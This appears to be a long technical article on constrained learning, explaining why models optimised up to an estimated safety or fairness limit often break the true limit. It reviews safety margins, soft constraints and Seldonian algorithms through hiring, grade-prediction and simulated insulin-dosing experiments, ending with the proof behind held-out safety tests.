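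Tong, Feng and Li (2016) describe the same problem with classifiers in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They consider cases like cancer diagnosis, where telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy is much worse than the opposite mistake, so users want to cap the rate of the worse error at, say, 5%. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, drawn from two overlapping bell curves. On each dataset, they chose the cutoff that minimised the other error while keeping the observed rate of the worse error at or below 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate of the worse error below 5%.

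Tong and colleagues also tried five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and averages the error rates measured on each. Again, only about half complied. When the parts are equal and there is nothing to train, that average equals the error rate on the whole dataset, so cross-validation added no information and left no margin.

A violation is more likely when several constraints are binding. If the errors are independent, a model optimised up to two estimated limits violates at least one constraint 75% of the time, and a model optimised up to four does so 94% of the time.

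### Safety margins

The obvious remedy is to stop short of the estimated limit. Instead of ĝ(θ, D) ≤ 0, developers can require

ĝ(θ, D) + z × (standard error of ĝ) ≤ 0.

With 16 harmful answers out of 200, the estimated standard error of ĥ is 1.9 percentage points. For z = 1.645, the optimiser must use 8% + 1.645 × 1.9 points, or about 11.2%, as the value of h. It then sets θ to 0.18, which gives a true harm of 1.8%.

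A violation now requires ĥ to be more than z standard errors too low. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens 16% of the time for z = 1, 5% for z = 1.645 and 2.3% for z = 2. These frequencies don't depend on the sample size either, but extra data now make the assistant more useful. When the sample shows the correct 10%, the optimiser picks θ = 0.15 with 200 labelled answers, 0.18 with 2,000 and 0.19 with 20,000. The ideal is 0.20.

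With a margin of fixed size, the chance of a violation falls as the sample grows. If the developers always aim for an estimated harm of 1.8%, they break the 2% limit 28% of the time with 200 answers, 6% of the time with 2,000 and about once in a million with 20,000. The same margin is therefore too small for 200 answers and larger than necessary for 20,000.

The normal approximation makes the margin too thin on the samples that look safest. With 200 answers and z = 1.645, the true chance of a violation is about 9% instead of the intended 5%. An exact binomial upper bound lowers it to about 3%.

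Tong and colleagues use an exact margin of this kind. They score examples kept out of training and choose the cutoff from the ranked scores so that the probability of exceeding the limit is at most δ. With a 5% limit, δ = 5% and 500 held-out examples of the class that the limit protects, the rule permits 16 errors instead of 25. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) shows that the rule needs n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α) of these examples, where α is the limit. With δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 examples for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit, the same 299 as in the earlier calculation for a test without violations. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses the method, with α and δ both set to 10% by default.

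Sometimes developers need an even wider margin while they search for a model. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes a procedure that picks a candidate on one part of the data and then tests it on another. During the search, the procedure predicts whether the candidate will pass the test. This prediction tends to be overconfident when the objective and the constraint conflict, so the tutorial doubles the margin, which it calls a hack. Some extra margin is necessary even without overfitting, because a candidate that only just meets the test's requirement on the first part of the data has about an even chance of failing on the second.

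### Soft constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Many training methods use a *soft constraint* rather than a strict limit. They multiply a penalty for undesirable behaviour by a weight λ and subtract the result from the objective. Even a large λ may not make violations very rare.

Take the assistant again, measure its usefulness by θ, and penalise only harm above the limit. With ĥ = 8%, the optimiser maximises

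θ − λ × max(0, 0.08θ − 0.02).

If λ is below 12.5, each extra answer is worth more than its penalty, so the assistant answers everything and true harm is 10%. For any λ above 12.5, the best choice is θ = 0.25, which gives a true harm of 2.5%. Raising λ from 13 to 13 million doesn't change the model, because the penalty is zero wherever the data show no violation.

A penalty on all measured harm, including harm below the limit, can move the model away from the limit, but how far it moves depends on the penalty's weight, λ, in a way that is hard to predict. Thomas and colleagues illustrated this with made-up data on 1,000 job applicants, where the undesirable behaviour was a difference in mean prediction error between two groups. A λ of about 4.9 reduced the average difference to 0.1. Half that weight left it well above 0.1, and double the weight made the predictions less accurate than necessary.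 The developers would have to know the true distribution to find the right value.

Even an unlimited weight can force only the measured gap to zero. In the earlier grade-prediction example, with 200 men and 200 women, the limit on the gap and the standard error of the measured gap were both 0.05 grade points. Suppose the optimiser can shift all predictions for one group by a constant. If it makes the gap on the sample exactly zero, the true gap still exceeds 0.05 about 32% of the time. Thomas and colleagues saw violations of this kind in their experiments with soft constraints.

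*Lagrange multipliers* avoid the need to choose λ by hand. The algorithm raises λ while the estimated constraint is violated and lowers it while there is room to spare. In the example, λ and θ are in balance at λ = 12.5 and θ = 0.25. This puts the model at the estimated limit, so the same problem of violations remains.

The multiplier does indicate how much an error will matter. At λ = 12.5, moving the limit by one percentage point changes θ by 12.5 points. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) includes this sensitivity in a bound on the error of constrained learning, along with the capacity of the model class and the sample size. Developers can therefore treat a large multiplier as a warning that small errors in the constraint will change the chosen model substantially.

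A penalty does help if it uses a more cautious estimate. In UMass' *Candidate Selection*, any candidate whose padded upper bound is above zero scores −100,000 minus the excess. The large penalty steers the search towards candidates whose padded bound is at most zero, but the protection against violations comes from the padding.

### When the model can fit the constraint itself

The assistant had only one parameter, so the optimiser could not affect which sampled answers were harmful, but it can with a flexible model. Suppose the model learns to recognise the 16 sampled requests that led to harmful answers, refuses those and answers everything else. Estimated harm is then zero, but true harm is close to 10%, because the model has learned nothing about other harmful requests. The error is no longer symmetric, because the selection effect now applies to every behaviour that the model can learn.

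Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, tested how much this happens in practice and tried to reduce it. Their method fits the model's parameters to a training set, as usual, but adjusts the multipliers based on violations on a separate validation set. As a baseline, they used the two sets combined for both steps, so that both approaches had the same total amount of data.

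The training set determines a model for each setting of the multipliers, so the validation set is used only to choose among those models. When there are only a few constraints, these models form a much smaller family than all the models a neural network can represent. Cotter and colleagues proved, for idealised versions of their algorithm, that the gap between validation and true violations depends on the number of constraints and the size of the validation set, but not on the complexity of the model. They acknowledge that the multipliers can still overfit the validation set.

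They tried simplified versions on four real datasets and averaged the results over 100 runs. The constraints were mostly about fairness. On the COMPAS data, for example, a neural network predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did reoffend, each of four groups' rate of positive predictions could exceed the overall rate by at most five percentage points. The table gives the largest violation of any constraint, in percentage points, for the simplified version closest to their theory. A negative number means the model stayed below every limit.

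| Dataset | One dataset: violation in training | One dataset: violation on test data | Two datasets: violation on test data | Test error, one dataset → two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% → 19.9% |
| Business Entity Resolution | 2.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% → 22.1% |
| Adult | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% → 16.9% |
| COMPAS | −0.5 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% → 37.8% |

On COMPAS, a model trained without any constraint violated the limit by 0.4 points on the training data and 4.6 points on the test data. Adding the constraint on the training data reduced the test violation only to 3.8 points. Training could correct only the part of the violation that appeared in the training data, and that part was small because the network had already fitted the training examples.

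Using separate data for the multipliers removed most of the test violation on COMPAS and about half on Adult. It also reduced accuracy somewhat, partly because it left only half the data for fitting the parameters. It made no difference on Business Entity Resolution, a Google dataset with 19 constraints, where neither method met all the limits even on the data used to enforce them. The test violations are somewhat overstated, since each is the largest of several noisy measurements, but this applies to both methods and can't explain the difference between 3.8 and 0.4.

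Cotter and colleagues deliberately chose neural networks more complex than the data required, but more recent work suggests that the problem isn't limited to that setup. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on COMPAS and measured unfairness differently, as the difference between men's and women's average predictions. They compared ordinary training with three methods that penalise unfairness. All four produced models that looked fairer on the training data than on new data, especially when there were few training examples. Some penalties narrowed this gap slightly, but others widened it, sometimes to twice the gap under ordinary training. The paper's theoretical bound on the gap grows with how much information the trained model retains about its training examples, and with the imbalance between the groups, since a small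 group gives a noisy average.

The same thing can happen when developers learn the constraint itself from data and then optimise against it. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) looked for the cheapest design of a chemical reactor that would still produce enough. They trained models to predict output from 1,000 noisy simulations, then used an optimiser to choose designs that met the predicted requirement. Optimisation favours extreme designs, so it tends to select ones whose output the model overestimates. The goal was for at least 90% of the chosen designs to meet the true requirement, but none of the four types of predictive model met that goal over 100 versions of the problem with different costs.

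Ovalle and colleagues then set aside 200 of the simulations to measure how wrong the predictions were, and used the errors to set a margin around each prediction. With the margin, all four types of model reached 90%. For neural networks, the objective was about 7% worse on average than with less cautious methods. Their guarantee assumes that, among designs that truly meet the requirement, those that pass with the margin are no more likely than the others to have unusually large prediction errors. Optimisation could easily break this assumption. It held approximately in their experiments, but they acknowledge that it may fail elsewhere.

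### Are regularisation and early stopping enough?

Standard remedies for overfitting can help with the part of the problem that comes from a model's flexibility. Regularisation penalises complexity, for instance by keeping a network's weights small, and early stopping ends training before the model has fitted the data too closely. In a simulation by Cotter and colleagues, using separate data for the multipliers helped least with linear models and most with the largest networks, as one would expect if simpler models overfit the constraint less. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) defines a notion of learnability that requires guarantees on the constraint as well as the objective, and one way to get them is to restrict the class of models. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) does this by capping the norm of the learned function, which is a form of regularisation.

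But the assistant with one adjustable parameter had nothing to overfit with, and it still broke the limit about half the time. The classifiers of Tong and colleagues, which had a single cutoff, also did. Making a model simpler can remove the extra violations that flexibility causes, but the optimiser will still go up to the estimated limit if the constraint binds.

Strong enough regularisation can stop the constraint from binding. Suppose the optimiser maximises θ − (c/2)θ², where c sets the strength of a penalty on large θ. Without a limit on harm, it would choose θ = 1/c. For c = 2 that is 0.5, so the harm limit still binds and the optimiser picks 0.25 as before. For c = 10 it picks 0.10, and true harm is a safe 1%, but the assistant answers only half as many requests as it safely could. The penalty then acts as a safety margin, but its size doesn't depend on the uncertainty in ĥ. Developers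 would need to know h to choose c well, and then they wouldn't need the penalty.

Early stopping has the same weakness. If training gradually raises θ from zero, stopping at 0.15 would keep the assistant within the limit. But if the developers wait until the estimated harm reaches 2%, they will stop at 0.25.

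## What the experiments of Thomas et al. show

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms alongside standard ones on made-up hiring data, real students' grades and a simulated patient with diabetes. In each setting, some standard algorithms returned models that broke the limit. Sampling error wasn't always the reason, because sometimes models that broke the limit scored better on the objective. More data won't fix that kind of violation, though a decent sample will reveal it. A violation caused by sampling error may not show up in the sample, but it shrinks as the sample grows.

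Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *Seldonian* if the probability that it returns a model that violates the constraint is at most δ. Their algorithms usually test a candidate model on separate data and return *No Solution Found* if it fails. A *quasi-Seldonian* algorithm relies on an approximate confidence bound, such as one derived by treating averages as normally distributed.

### Hiring: a gap that more data won't close

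The hiring example and all its figures come from the 2017 preprint. An employer wants to predict applicants' aptitude from a single score for résumé quality. Half of the applicants belong to group A, whose aptitudes average 1, and half to group B, whose aptitudes average −1. Within each group, aptitudes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The résumé score is the applicant's aptitude plus random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The employer predicts aptitude from the score with a straight line, without using the applicant's group.

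The *discriminatory statistic* d(θ) is group A's mean prediction error minus group B's. It is the same kind of gap as in the grade constraint, before taking the absolute value. The limit is 0.1, so g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.1.

Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 datasets of 1,000 applicants each and fitted a line to each dataset by least squares, which minimises the average squared error. They knew the true distribution, so they could calculate the true gap for every line. The gap averaged −0.67, a large bias in favour of group B given that most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3.

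With unlimited data, least squares would predict aptitude as two-thirds of the résumé score. Group A has an average résumé score of 1, so its average prediction is 0.67, which is 0.33 below its true average aptitude. The line overrates group B by the same amount, so the difference is −0.67. Because résumé scores are noisy, the most accurate line pulls every prediction towards the overall average of zero, which hurts the group above the average and helps the group below it.

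Thomas and colleagues considered other possible causes. The groups are equally large, so neither is a neglected minority, and the recorded aptitudes are correct. They also argued that the straight line isn't to blame, because no predictor of any shape has a lower average squared error. But their proof mistakenly treats the two groups' combined aptitudes as a single bell curve. The most accurate prediction for a résumé score of x is actually x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2), which is slightly curved. This hardly affects their conclusion, since the curve still has a gap of −0.65.

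So the bias comes from the objective. For any line in this example, the true gap is twice the slope minus 2, so removing the gap requires a slope of 1, which raises the average squared error from 0.67 to 1. Even reducing the gap to 0.1 requires a slope of 0.95, which gives an error of about 0.91. An algorithm that only minimises squared error will never choose either of these lines.

The least-squares line isn't a false pass either. For a fixed line with a slope of two-thirds, the gap measured on 1,000 applicants has a standard error of about 0.05, so the measured gap would exceed the limit by about 12 standard errors. Anyone who calculated it would see the violation.

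### Hiring: gaps that the sample hides

False passes appear once an algorithm is designed to close the gap on the sample. In the preprint's extreme case, for example, a soft constraint brings the measured gap to zero, but the true gap is large.

In the hiring example, we can work out how often this should happen. If the penalty is heavy enough to make the sample gap exactly zero, the algorithm sets the slope to the difference between the groups' mean aptitudes in the sample, divided by the difference between their mean résumé scores. With unlimited data this would be 2/2 = 1, the correct slope. In a finite sample, the noise in the résumé scores doesn't quite cancel out, so the slope is a little too high or too low. With m applicants, the true gap has a standard deviation of about 2/√m.

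| Applicants | Gap on the sample | Typical size of the true gap (one standard deviation) | Chance that the true gap exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.20 | 62% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.10 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.06 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.02 | about one in a million |

Every model in this table has a gap of zero on its own data. With 1,000 applicants, about one in nine of these models still exceeds the limit of 0.1. The chance of exceeding it falls as the sample grows, because aiming for a gap of zero leaves the full 0.1 as a safety margin.

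The preprint contains another false pass, in a passage about fitting a separate line to each group. A least-squares line with an intercept has an average error of exactly zero on the data used to fit it. Two separate lines therefore always show a sample gap of zero, whatever the data. Thomas and colleagues constructed a distribution on which they fitted such lines to five applicants from each group. Over 1,000 datasets, the true gap averaged 0.42. With enough data it would be close to zero, so sampling is the whole cause. (Five applicants per group is an extreme case, and few people would trust a line fitted to so little data.)

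### How much data the guarantee requires

Thomas and colleagues also compared the algorithms on the hiring problem at many sample sizes, with 2,000 trials, δ = 5% and a limit of 0.1. Their Seldonian algorithm, whose bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, never returned a line that broke the limit, but it needed around 500,000 applicants to return a line in most trials. The quasi-Seldonian version, which uses Student's t-test, needed around 1,500 and broke the limit less than 5% of the time. The soft-constrained algorithm returned a line every time, but with little data the line often discriminated too much, even under a heavy penalty.

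Hoeffding's inequality is again the looser method, because it allows for the largest possible prediction error, whereas the t-test uses the spread of the errors in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality needed about 330 times as much data, which suggests that its margin is roughly 18 times as wide. Even the Hoeffding version had no exact guarantee here, because the user has to supply a bound on the errors, and normally distributed errors will sometimes exceed any finite bound.

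When data are scarce, the Seldonian algorithms avoid violations mostly by returning *No Solution Found*. With 500 applicants, an employer using the t-test version would usually have to keep the existing hiring process. By the calculation above, a heavily penalised line would comply with the limit about three times in four, but the employer couldn't tell whether its own line did. Whether it is better to use the line or keep the existing process depends on how bad a violation would be and how good that process is.

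### Grade prediction

In the experiment on the 43,303 Brazilian students, the predictors took nine exam scores as input but, as in the hiring example, not the student's group. Grades ran from 0 to 4. Thomas and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation: they trained on all the students but one, predicted the remaining student's grade, and repeated this for every student. The limit on the gap was again 0.05, with δ = 5%.

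| Method | Size of the gap (grade points) | Within the limit on the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.28 | No |
| Neural network | 0.27 | No |
| Random forest | 0.27 | No |
| Soft constraint, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 | No |
| Soft constraint, λ = 1 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Quasi-Seldonian | 0.03 | Yes |
| Quasi-Seldonian with a soft constraint, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Quasi-Seldonian with a soft constraint, λ = 1 | 0.00 | Yes |

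These figures come from the preprint. Thomas and colleagues show the same pattern in *Science*, where the standard methods overpredict men's grades and underpredict women's. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a summary of the research for general readers, calls a gap of this size significant discrimination against female students.

Least squares, the neural network and the random forest were trained without a limit on the gap, and their gaps on the data were more than five times the limit. Sampling error can't explain this. Even if individual prediction errors had a standard deviation of a whole grade point, the gap between two groups of about 21,650 students each would have a standard error of about 0.01. These models discriminate by the chosen definition, and in the terms of the earlier table they are detected violations rather than false passes.

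The most likely explanation resembles the hiring example. If women earn higher grades than men with the same exam scores, an accurate predictor that sees only the scores will underrate women and overrate men. Collecting data on more students wouldn't change that. The same effect also explains why three very different methods produced almost the same gap.

The soft-constrained model with λ = 1 is the closest example of the finite-data problem. Its gap of 0.04 meets the naive criterion, but according to the preprint, the error bars indicate that it could be above 0.05 with a probability greater than δ. The data therefore don't rule out a violation with enough confidence, though the model may not have broken the limit. At λ = 0.1, the penalty was too weak to close the gap. The quasi-Seldonian version with the same λ had a gap of 0.03 because it enforces the limit separately from the penalty.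 Its predictions had a slightly higher squared error than those of the standard methods.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a model in all 43,303 rounds of cross-validation. This is much weaker evidence than 43,303 separate trials would be, because any two rounds share all but one of their training students and so produce nearly identical models. Together, the rounds amount to something like one trial on one large dataset. The experiment supports the claim that the returned models met the limit, but it doesn't show how often the algorithm would return a model that violates the limit on fresh datasets of the same size, which would take many separate trials to estimate.

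### Classifiers that already aim for fairness

In another experiment, which isn't in the preprint, Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials in which algorithms predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0. They varied the amount of training data and applied five definitions of fairness, one at a time. They compared Seldonian classifiers with two existing methods that try to produce fair classifiers, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Both existing methods violated at least one of the fairness limits, while the Seldonian classifiers violated none.

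The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E*, which documents a software library for building these algorithms, lists the five limits. Two compare the shares of men and women who the classifier predicts will reach 3.0. One of these requires the lower share to be at least 80% of the higher, and the other caps the difference at 20 percentage points. Two more cap the differences in false negative rates and in false positive rates at 20 points each, and the last caps the sum of those two differences at 35 points.

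This looks like a better test of the finite-data problem, because the competing algorithms were designed to be fair. But their violations could have had several causes. Thomas and colleagues used the first public version of Fairlearn, which supported fewer of these constraints than later versions, so in some comparisons it probably enforced a different definition of fairness from the one they measured. They also ran it with tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. If the tolerance limits the difference between two rates, the 1.0 setting imposes no constraint, because such a difference can't exceed 1.

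The Seldonian Toolkit repeated the experiment with a newer version of Fairlearn and 50 trials for each amount of data. The new version was much more accurate but still broke the limits, including the 80% rule, which it broke with high probability at most sample sizes. The tutorial attributes this to the lack of a safety test. The missing test explains why nothing stopped the violating models, but not why the algorithm chose them.

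Sampling error can cause frequent violations even as the data grow, because a model that an optimiser pushes up to an estimated limit breaks the true limit about half the time at every sample size. The size of the violations helps identify the cause. If they shrink towards zero as the data grow, sampling is the likely cause, and if they stay large, the algorithm is enforcing the wrong thing or enforcing it too weakly. The charts in *Science* show only how often each classifier broke the limit. UMass Amherst describes the behaviour of the competing algorithms as "wildly unfair" under at least one definition, which suggests that at least some violations were too large to be sampling error alone.

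The number of trials also limits what we can conclude about the Seldonian algorithms. With no violations in 250 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate at a given sample size is 1.2%, well below δ. For the 50 trials in the repeat, the bound is 5.8%, so those trials alone can't quite confirm a failure rate below 5%.

### Simulated insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar too high, which does harm over time, while too much can make it dangerously low within hours. A common formula for the dose is

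dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR,

where CF and CR are two numbers that a doctor adjusts for each patient. A lower CR means more insulin for the same meal.

Thomas and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could improve these settings safely. They tested this on one virtual adult in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some animal trials. In the preprint, the doctor starts with a CR range of 8.5 to 11 and a CF range of 10 to 15. Each simulated day uses one pair of values drawn at random from within these limits. After some simulated weeks or months, the algorithm may choose one of 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the original.

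The reward penalises the squared distance of blood sugar from a healthy level and counts it twice as heavily below that level as above it. The constraint uses a separate measure that ignores high blood sugar:

g(θ) = (expected penalty for low blood sugar under the new range) − (the same under the original range).

A new range violates the constraint if it makes low blood sugar worse than the doctor's range does. The standard algorithm had no such constraint and chose whichever of the 27 ranges had the highest estimated overall reward. Over 200 trials, it often chose ranges that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar, while the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never chose such a range.

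### Importance sampling and its noise

Neither algorithm could try out a new range on the patient before recommending it. They had to estimate its effect from days on which the patient used settings drawn from the old range. *Importance sampling* does this by reweighting past outcomes. Each day's outcome gets the weight

(probability of that day's settings under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy),

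where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, here a random draw from a range of settings. The average of the weighted outcomes is an unbiased estimate of how the new policy would do, provided that the old policy sometimes uses every setting that the new one might use.

In this experiment, each new range covers a quarter of the old one, so its settings are four times as likely as before. Days with settings inside the new range get a weight of 4, and all other days get 0. With 60 days of data, only about 15 have a nonzero weight for any one range.

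Plain importance sampling adds some avoidable noise because the number of days inside the new range is random, with an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 3.4. Even if every day had the same outcome, the estimate would typically be off by 22%. Thomas and colleagues used a variant that corrects for this. With uniform ranges like these, it amounts to averaging the outcomes of the days inside the new range.

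The days themselves also add noise. Meals vary in size and timing, and the body's response varies too, so the same settings can produce a good day or a bad one. Thomas et al. needed 44,000 simulated days to map how the reward depends on the settings, and they note that daily variation is large compared with the differences between the settings' average outcomes.

Suppose that a harmful range and a safe one don't overlap, and that the standard deviation of daily rewards is three times the difference between the two ranges' average rewards. With 20 days of data, about five fall in each range, and the harmful one looks better about 30% of the time. This happens about 18% of the time with 60 days and about 6% with 180. The real algorithm had 27 ranges to choose from, which gives a harmful range more chances to look better by luck, although many of the ranges overlap and share days.

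Importance sampling is noisier in most applications than in the insulin experiment. When a policy makes many decisions in sequence, the weight for the whole sequence is the product of the weights for each decision, so a few sequences can dominate the estimate. Here, the algorithm picks the settings only once a day, which avoids this problem. Thomas and colleagues also reduced the noise with a *control variate*. They predicted the outcomes with a rough model of the patient and used the predictions to cancel part of the random variation in the estimate. Doctors couldn't have used the model to choose the settings directly, because the settings with the best predicted outcomes caused frequent low blood sugar.

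### How much of the insulin result is noise?

The result could easily look like the effect of a badly chosen reward. The reward weighs low blood sugar against high blood sugar, so perhaps a policy that caused slightly more low blood sugar but much less high blood sugar really did earn a higher reward. In that case, more data wouldn't help.

The standard algorithm became safer as it received more data. In the preprint, it avoided increasing hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) in at least 95% of trials once it had about 75 days of data. If the reward had favoured harmful settings, more data would have made the algorithm choose them more reliably.

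The captions in *Science* provide even better evidence. The doctor's original range has an expected reward of −0.1116. Thomas and colleagues report that whenever the standard algorithm chose a range with a lower expected reward, that range also increased low blood sugar. They treat any range with a reward at or above this level as safe. The harmful ranges were therefore worse than the doctor's range on the algorithm's own objective, and the algorithm would have rejected them if it had used the true expected rewards. It chose them only because it overestimated their rewards, so noise accounts for essentially all of the violations in this experiment.

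This is the optimizer's curse. The standard algorithm took the best of 27 noisy estimates, and when data were scarce, the best estimate often belonged to a range whose days in the data happened to be good. The algorithm never compared the estimated amount of low blood sugar with a limit, so this isn't quite a false pass. The chosen range probably would have met such a limit on the data, since the days that made its reward look good must also have had little low blood sugar. But the published comparison doesn't test this directly.

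The quasi-Seldonian algorithm protected itself by dividing δ. It used the same data to check all 27 ranges and needed one more bound for the original range, so it allowed each bound an error probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%. It began to return new ranges frequently at around 100 to 150 days and almost always did so by 180. Thomas and colleagues describe the delay after day 75 as the cost of the guarantee. A patient could have switched safely a month or two earlier in most trials, but nobody would have known that from the data. (The *Science* version reports safe improvements with one to five months of data, compared with three to six in the preprint's summary.)

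With no violations in 200 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at any one sample size is 1.5%. The algorithm's bounds rely on the t-test, though, and the low noise helped. Without the control variate, the algorithm sometimes returned a harmful range, but still much less than 5% of the time.

### A second simulated patient

These results come from one virtual patient and a starting range that deliberately included dangerous settings. Thomas and colleagues correctly reply that one example is enough to show that a standard algorithm can behave badly, but one example doesn't tell us how common the problem is.

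The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* repeated the experiment with an open-source simulator, a different virtual adult and 100 trials. The standard algorithm still broke the constraint with up to 100 days of data, while the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm first returned a solution at about 15 days but needed about 1,000 days to return one every time. When it returned a solution, its overall reward matched the standard algorithm's.

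Under the starting range, the average overall penalty was about 6.1, of which 5.4 came from low blood sugar. An algorithm that reduced the overall penalty would therefore almost certainly reduce low blood sugar too. This means the repeat shows the effect of noise fairly clearly, but its constraint was unusually easy to satisfy. When the objective and the constraint conflict, as in the hiring example, a standard algorithm can keep violating the constraint no matter how much data it gets.

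An early version of the Seldonian Toolkit experiment let the algorithm choose a new range of any size and shape inside the old one. The algorithm shrank the range until it contained only a few days of data. A tiny range can contain only good days by chance, and there are many tiny ranges to search through. Penalising small ranges didn't fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the area at one-third of the original. Flexibility also let neural networks overfit a fairness constraint, but this algorithm had only the four edges of a rectangle to adjust.

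Neither insulin experiment tests an algorithm that requires the estimated amount of low blood sugar not to rise but leaves no margin for error. That comparison would isolate a false pass, because if this algorithm also returned harmful ranges, they would have looked safe on its own data. The earlier experiments of Cotter and colleagues come closer, because they measured the same constraint on training and test data. The best evidence from Thomas and colleagues is the hiring example, where they knew the true distribution and could calculate exactly how unfair an apparently fair line was.

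## Why a test on untouched data works, and what it guarantees

In the hiring and grade experiments, the Seldonian algorithms choose a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. The choice still favours models with lucky errors, but there is no particular reason for a model that was lucky on the first part to be lucky on the second. A short proof shows that such an algorithm returns a violating model with probability at most δ. The probability that a returned model is a violator can be higher than δ, and in some cases most returned models are violators.

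### The algorithm step by step

The user supplies a dataset D, an objective to maximise, an estimate ĝ of the constraint function and a tolerable failure probability δ. As UMass sets it out, the algorithm then has four steps:

1. Split D into selection data D₁ and test data D₂.
2. Using only D₁, choose one candidate model θ_c.
3. Using only D₂, compute U, an upper confidence bound on g(θ_c) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
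4. If U ≤ 0, return θ_c. Otherwise, return No Solution Found.

The last two steps make up the safety test. The bound can come from any valid method. With Student's t-test it is

U = mean + t × s / √n₂,

where the mean and the standard deviation s describe the individual estimates of g on the test data, n₂ is the number of test observations, and t is about 1.65 for δ = 5% and a large sample. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin added to the mean is the one given earlier, √( ln(1/δ) / 2n₂ ), times the width of the range in which the individual estimates can lie.

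The guarantee depends only on the safety test. UMass points out that step 2 can use any method that doesn't use D₂. The candidate could even come from someone who wanted to break the limit, provided they hadn't seen D₂.

### The proof, and where independence enters

Suppose that the selection data are fixed, so the candidate is fixed too. If g(θ_c) ≤ 0, the algorithm can't return a violator, whatever the test data look like. If g(θ_c) > 0, it returns a violator only when U ≤ 0. U then lies below the true value g(θ_c), and an upper confidence bound does this with probability at most δ. In both cases,

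Pr( the algorithm returns a violator | D₁ ) ≤ δ.

This is true for every possible D₁, so it is also true on average over all of them, which proves the guarantee.

The confidence bound holds only for a model fixed before anyone looks at the test data, so the proof requires D₂ to be independent of D₁. Given that independence, knowing D₁ (and therefore θ_c) doesn't change the distribution of D₂. The bound therefore applies to θ_c as if it had been fixed in advance.

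If the algorithm used the same data for both steps, fixing the selection data would also fix the test data, and no randomness would be left for the bound to describe. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent observations. When all the data influence the choice of candidate, the candidate's scores on those data depend on one another through that choice. In the earlier example of 20 chatbots just over the limit, at least one passed the strict test 63% of the time, but if the developers instead pick their favourite using other data and test only that one, it passes 4.9% of the time.

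A random split doesn't always make the two parts independent. If the prompts consist of 30 templates with ten rewordings each, nearly every template will have rewordings in both parts. A model that has learned to refuse the harmful templates in D₁ will then look harmless on D₂ too. Developers can avoid this by keeping all the rewordings of a template in the same part.

An alternative to splitting is to test every candidate on the same data and divide δ among the tests, as Thomas and colleagues did with all 27 options in the insulin experiment. With 20 candidate chatbots and δ = 5%, each would have to pass at δ = 0.25%, which takes at least 597 prompts without a violation. After a split, the single candidate needs 299, however many models the developers considered. Splitting therefore needs fewer prompts in total here if the developers can choose well with fewer than 298 selection prompts.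 Ordinary training has infinitely many candidates, so developers can't divide δ among them.

With several constraints, the candidate has to pass a separate test for each. Thomas and colleagues define the guarantee separately for each constraint, with its own δ, and tell users who want all the constraints to hold together to combine them into one. This algorithm gives a stronger guarantee than the definition requires, because the probability that it returns a model that breaks at least one constraint is no higher than the largest δ. This bound holds because the algorithm can return a candidate that breaks a constraint only if the candidate passes the test for that constraint.

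The same argument applies to the cap on the grade gap. Thomas and colleagues split the cap into two limits, one in each direction, and test each at δ/2. The true gap can't exceed both limits at once, so they could have tested each at the full δ and needed slightly less data.

### Three bounds on 300 prompts

Suppose the developers of the chatbot with the 1% limit have set aside 300 test prompts. Because they are counting violations, they can use an exact binomial bound, which is the violation rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur only 5% of the time. The chatbot passes only if it has no violations, which gives a bound of 0.99%. A single violation would raise the bound to 1.57%.

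The table compares this test with the naive criterion and with the two bounds that Thomas and colleagues use. The last three columns give the chance that a model passes, depending on its true violation rate.

| Criterion, 300 prompts | Most violations that pass | True rate 0.5% | Just over 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, ĝ ≤ 0 | 3 | 93.5% | 65% | 14.9% |
| t-test | 1 | 56% | 20% | 1.7% |
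| Exact binomial | 0 | 22% | 4.9% | 0.23% |
| Hoeffding | No model can pass | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The exact test rejects nearly all models with a true rate of 2%, but it also rejects 78% of models with a rate of 0.5%, which is well under the limit. Using ten times as much data, or 3,000 prompts, solves most of this problem. The exact test then allows 20 violations, so the 0.5% model passes 92% of the time, a model just over the limit passes 3.5% of the time, and the 2% model almost never passes.

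Hoeffding's inequality is valid here but useless, since its margin of 7.1 percentage points puts even a clean record far above the limit.

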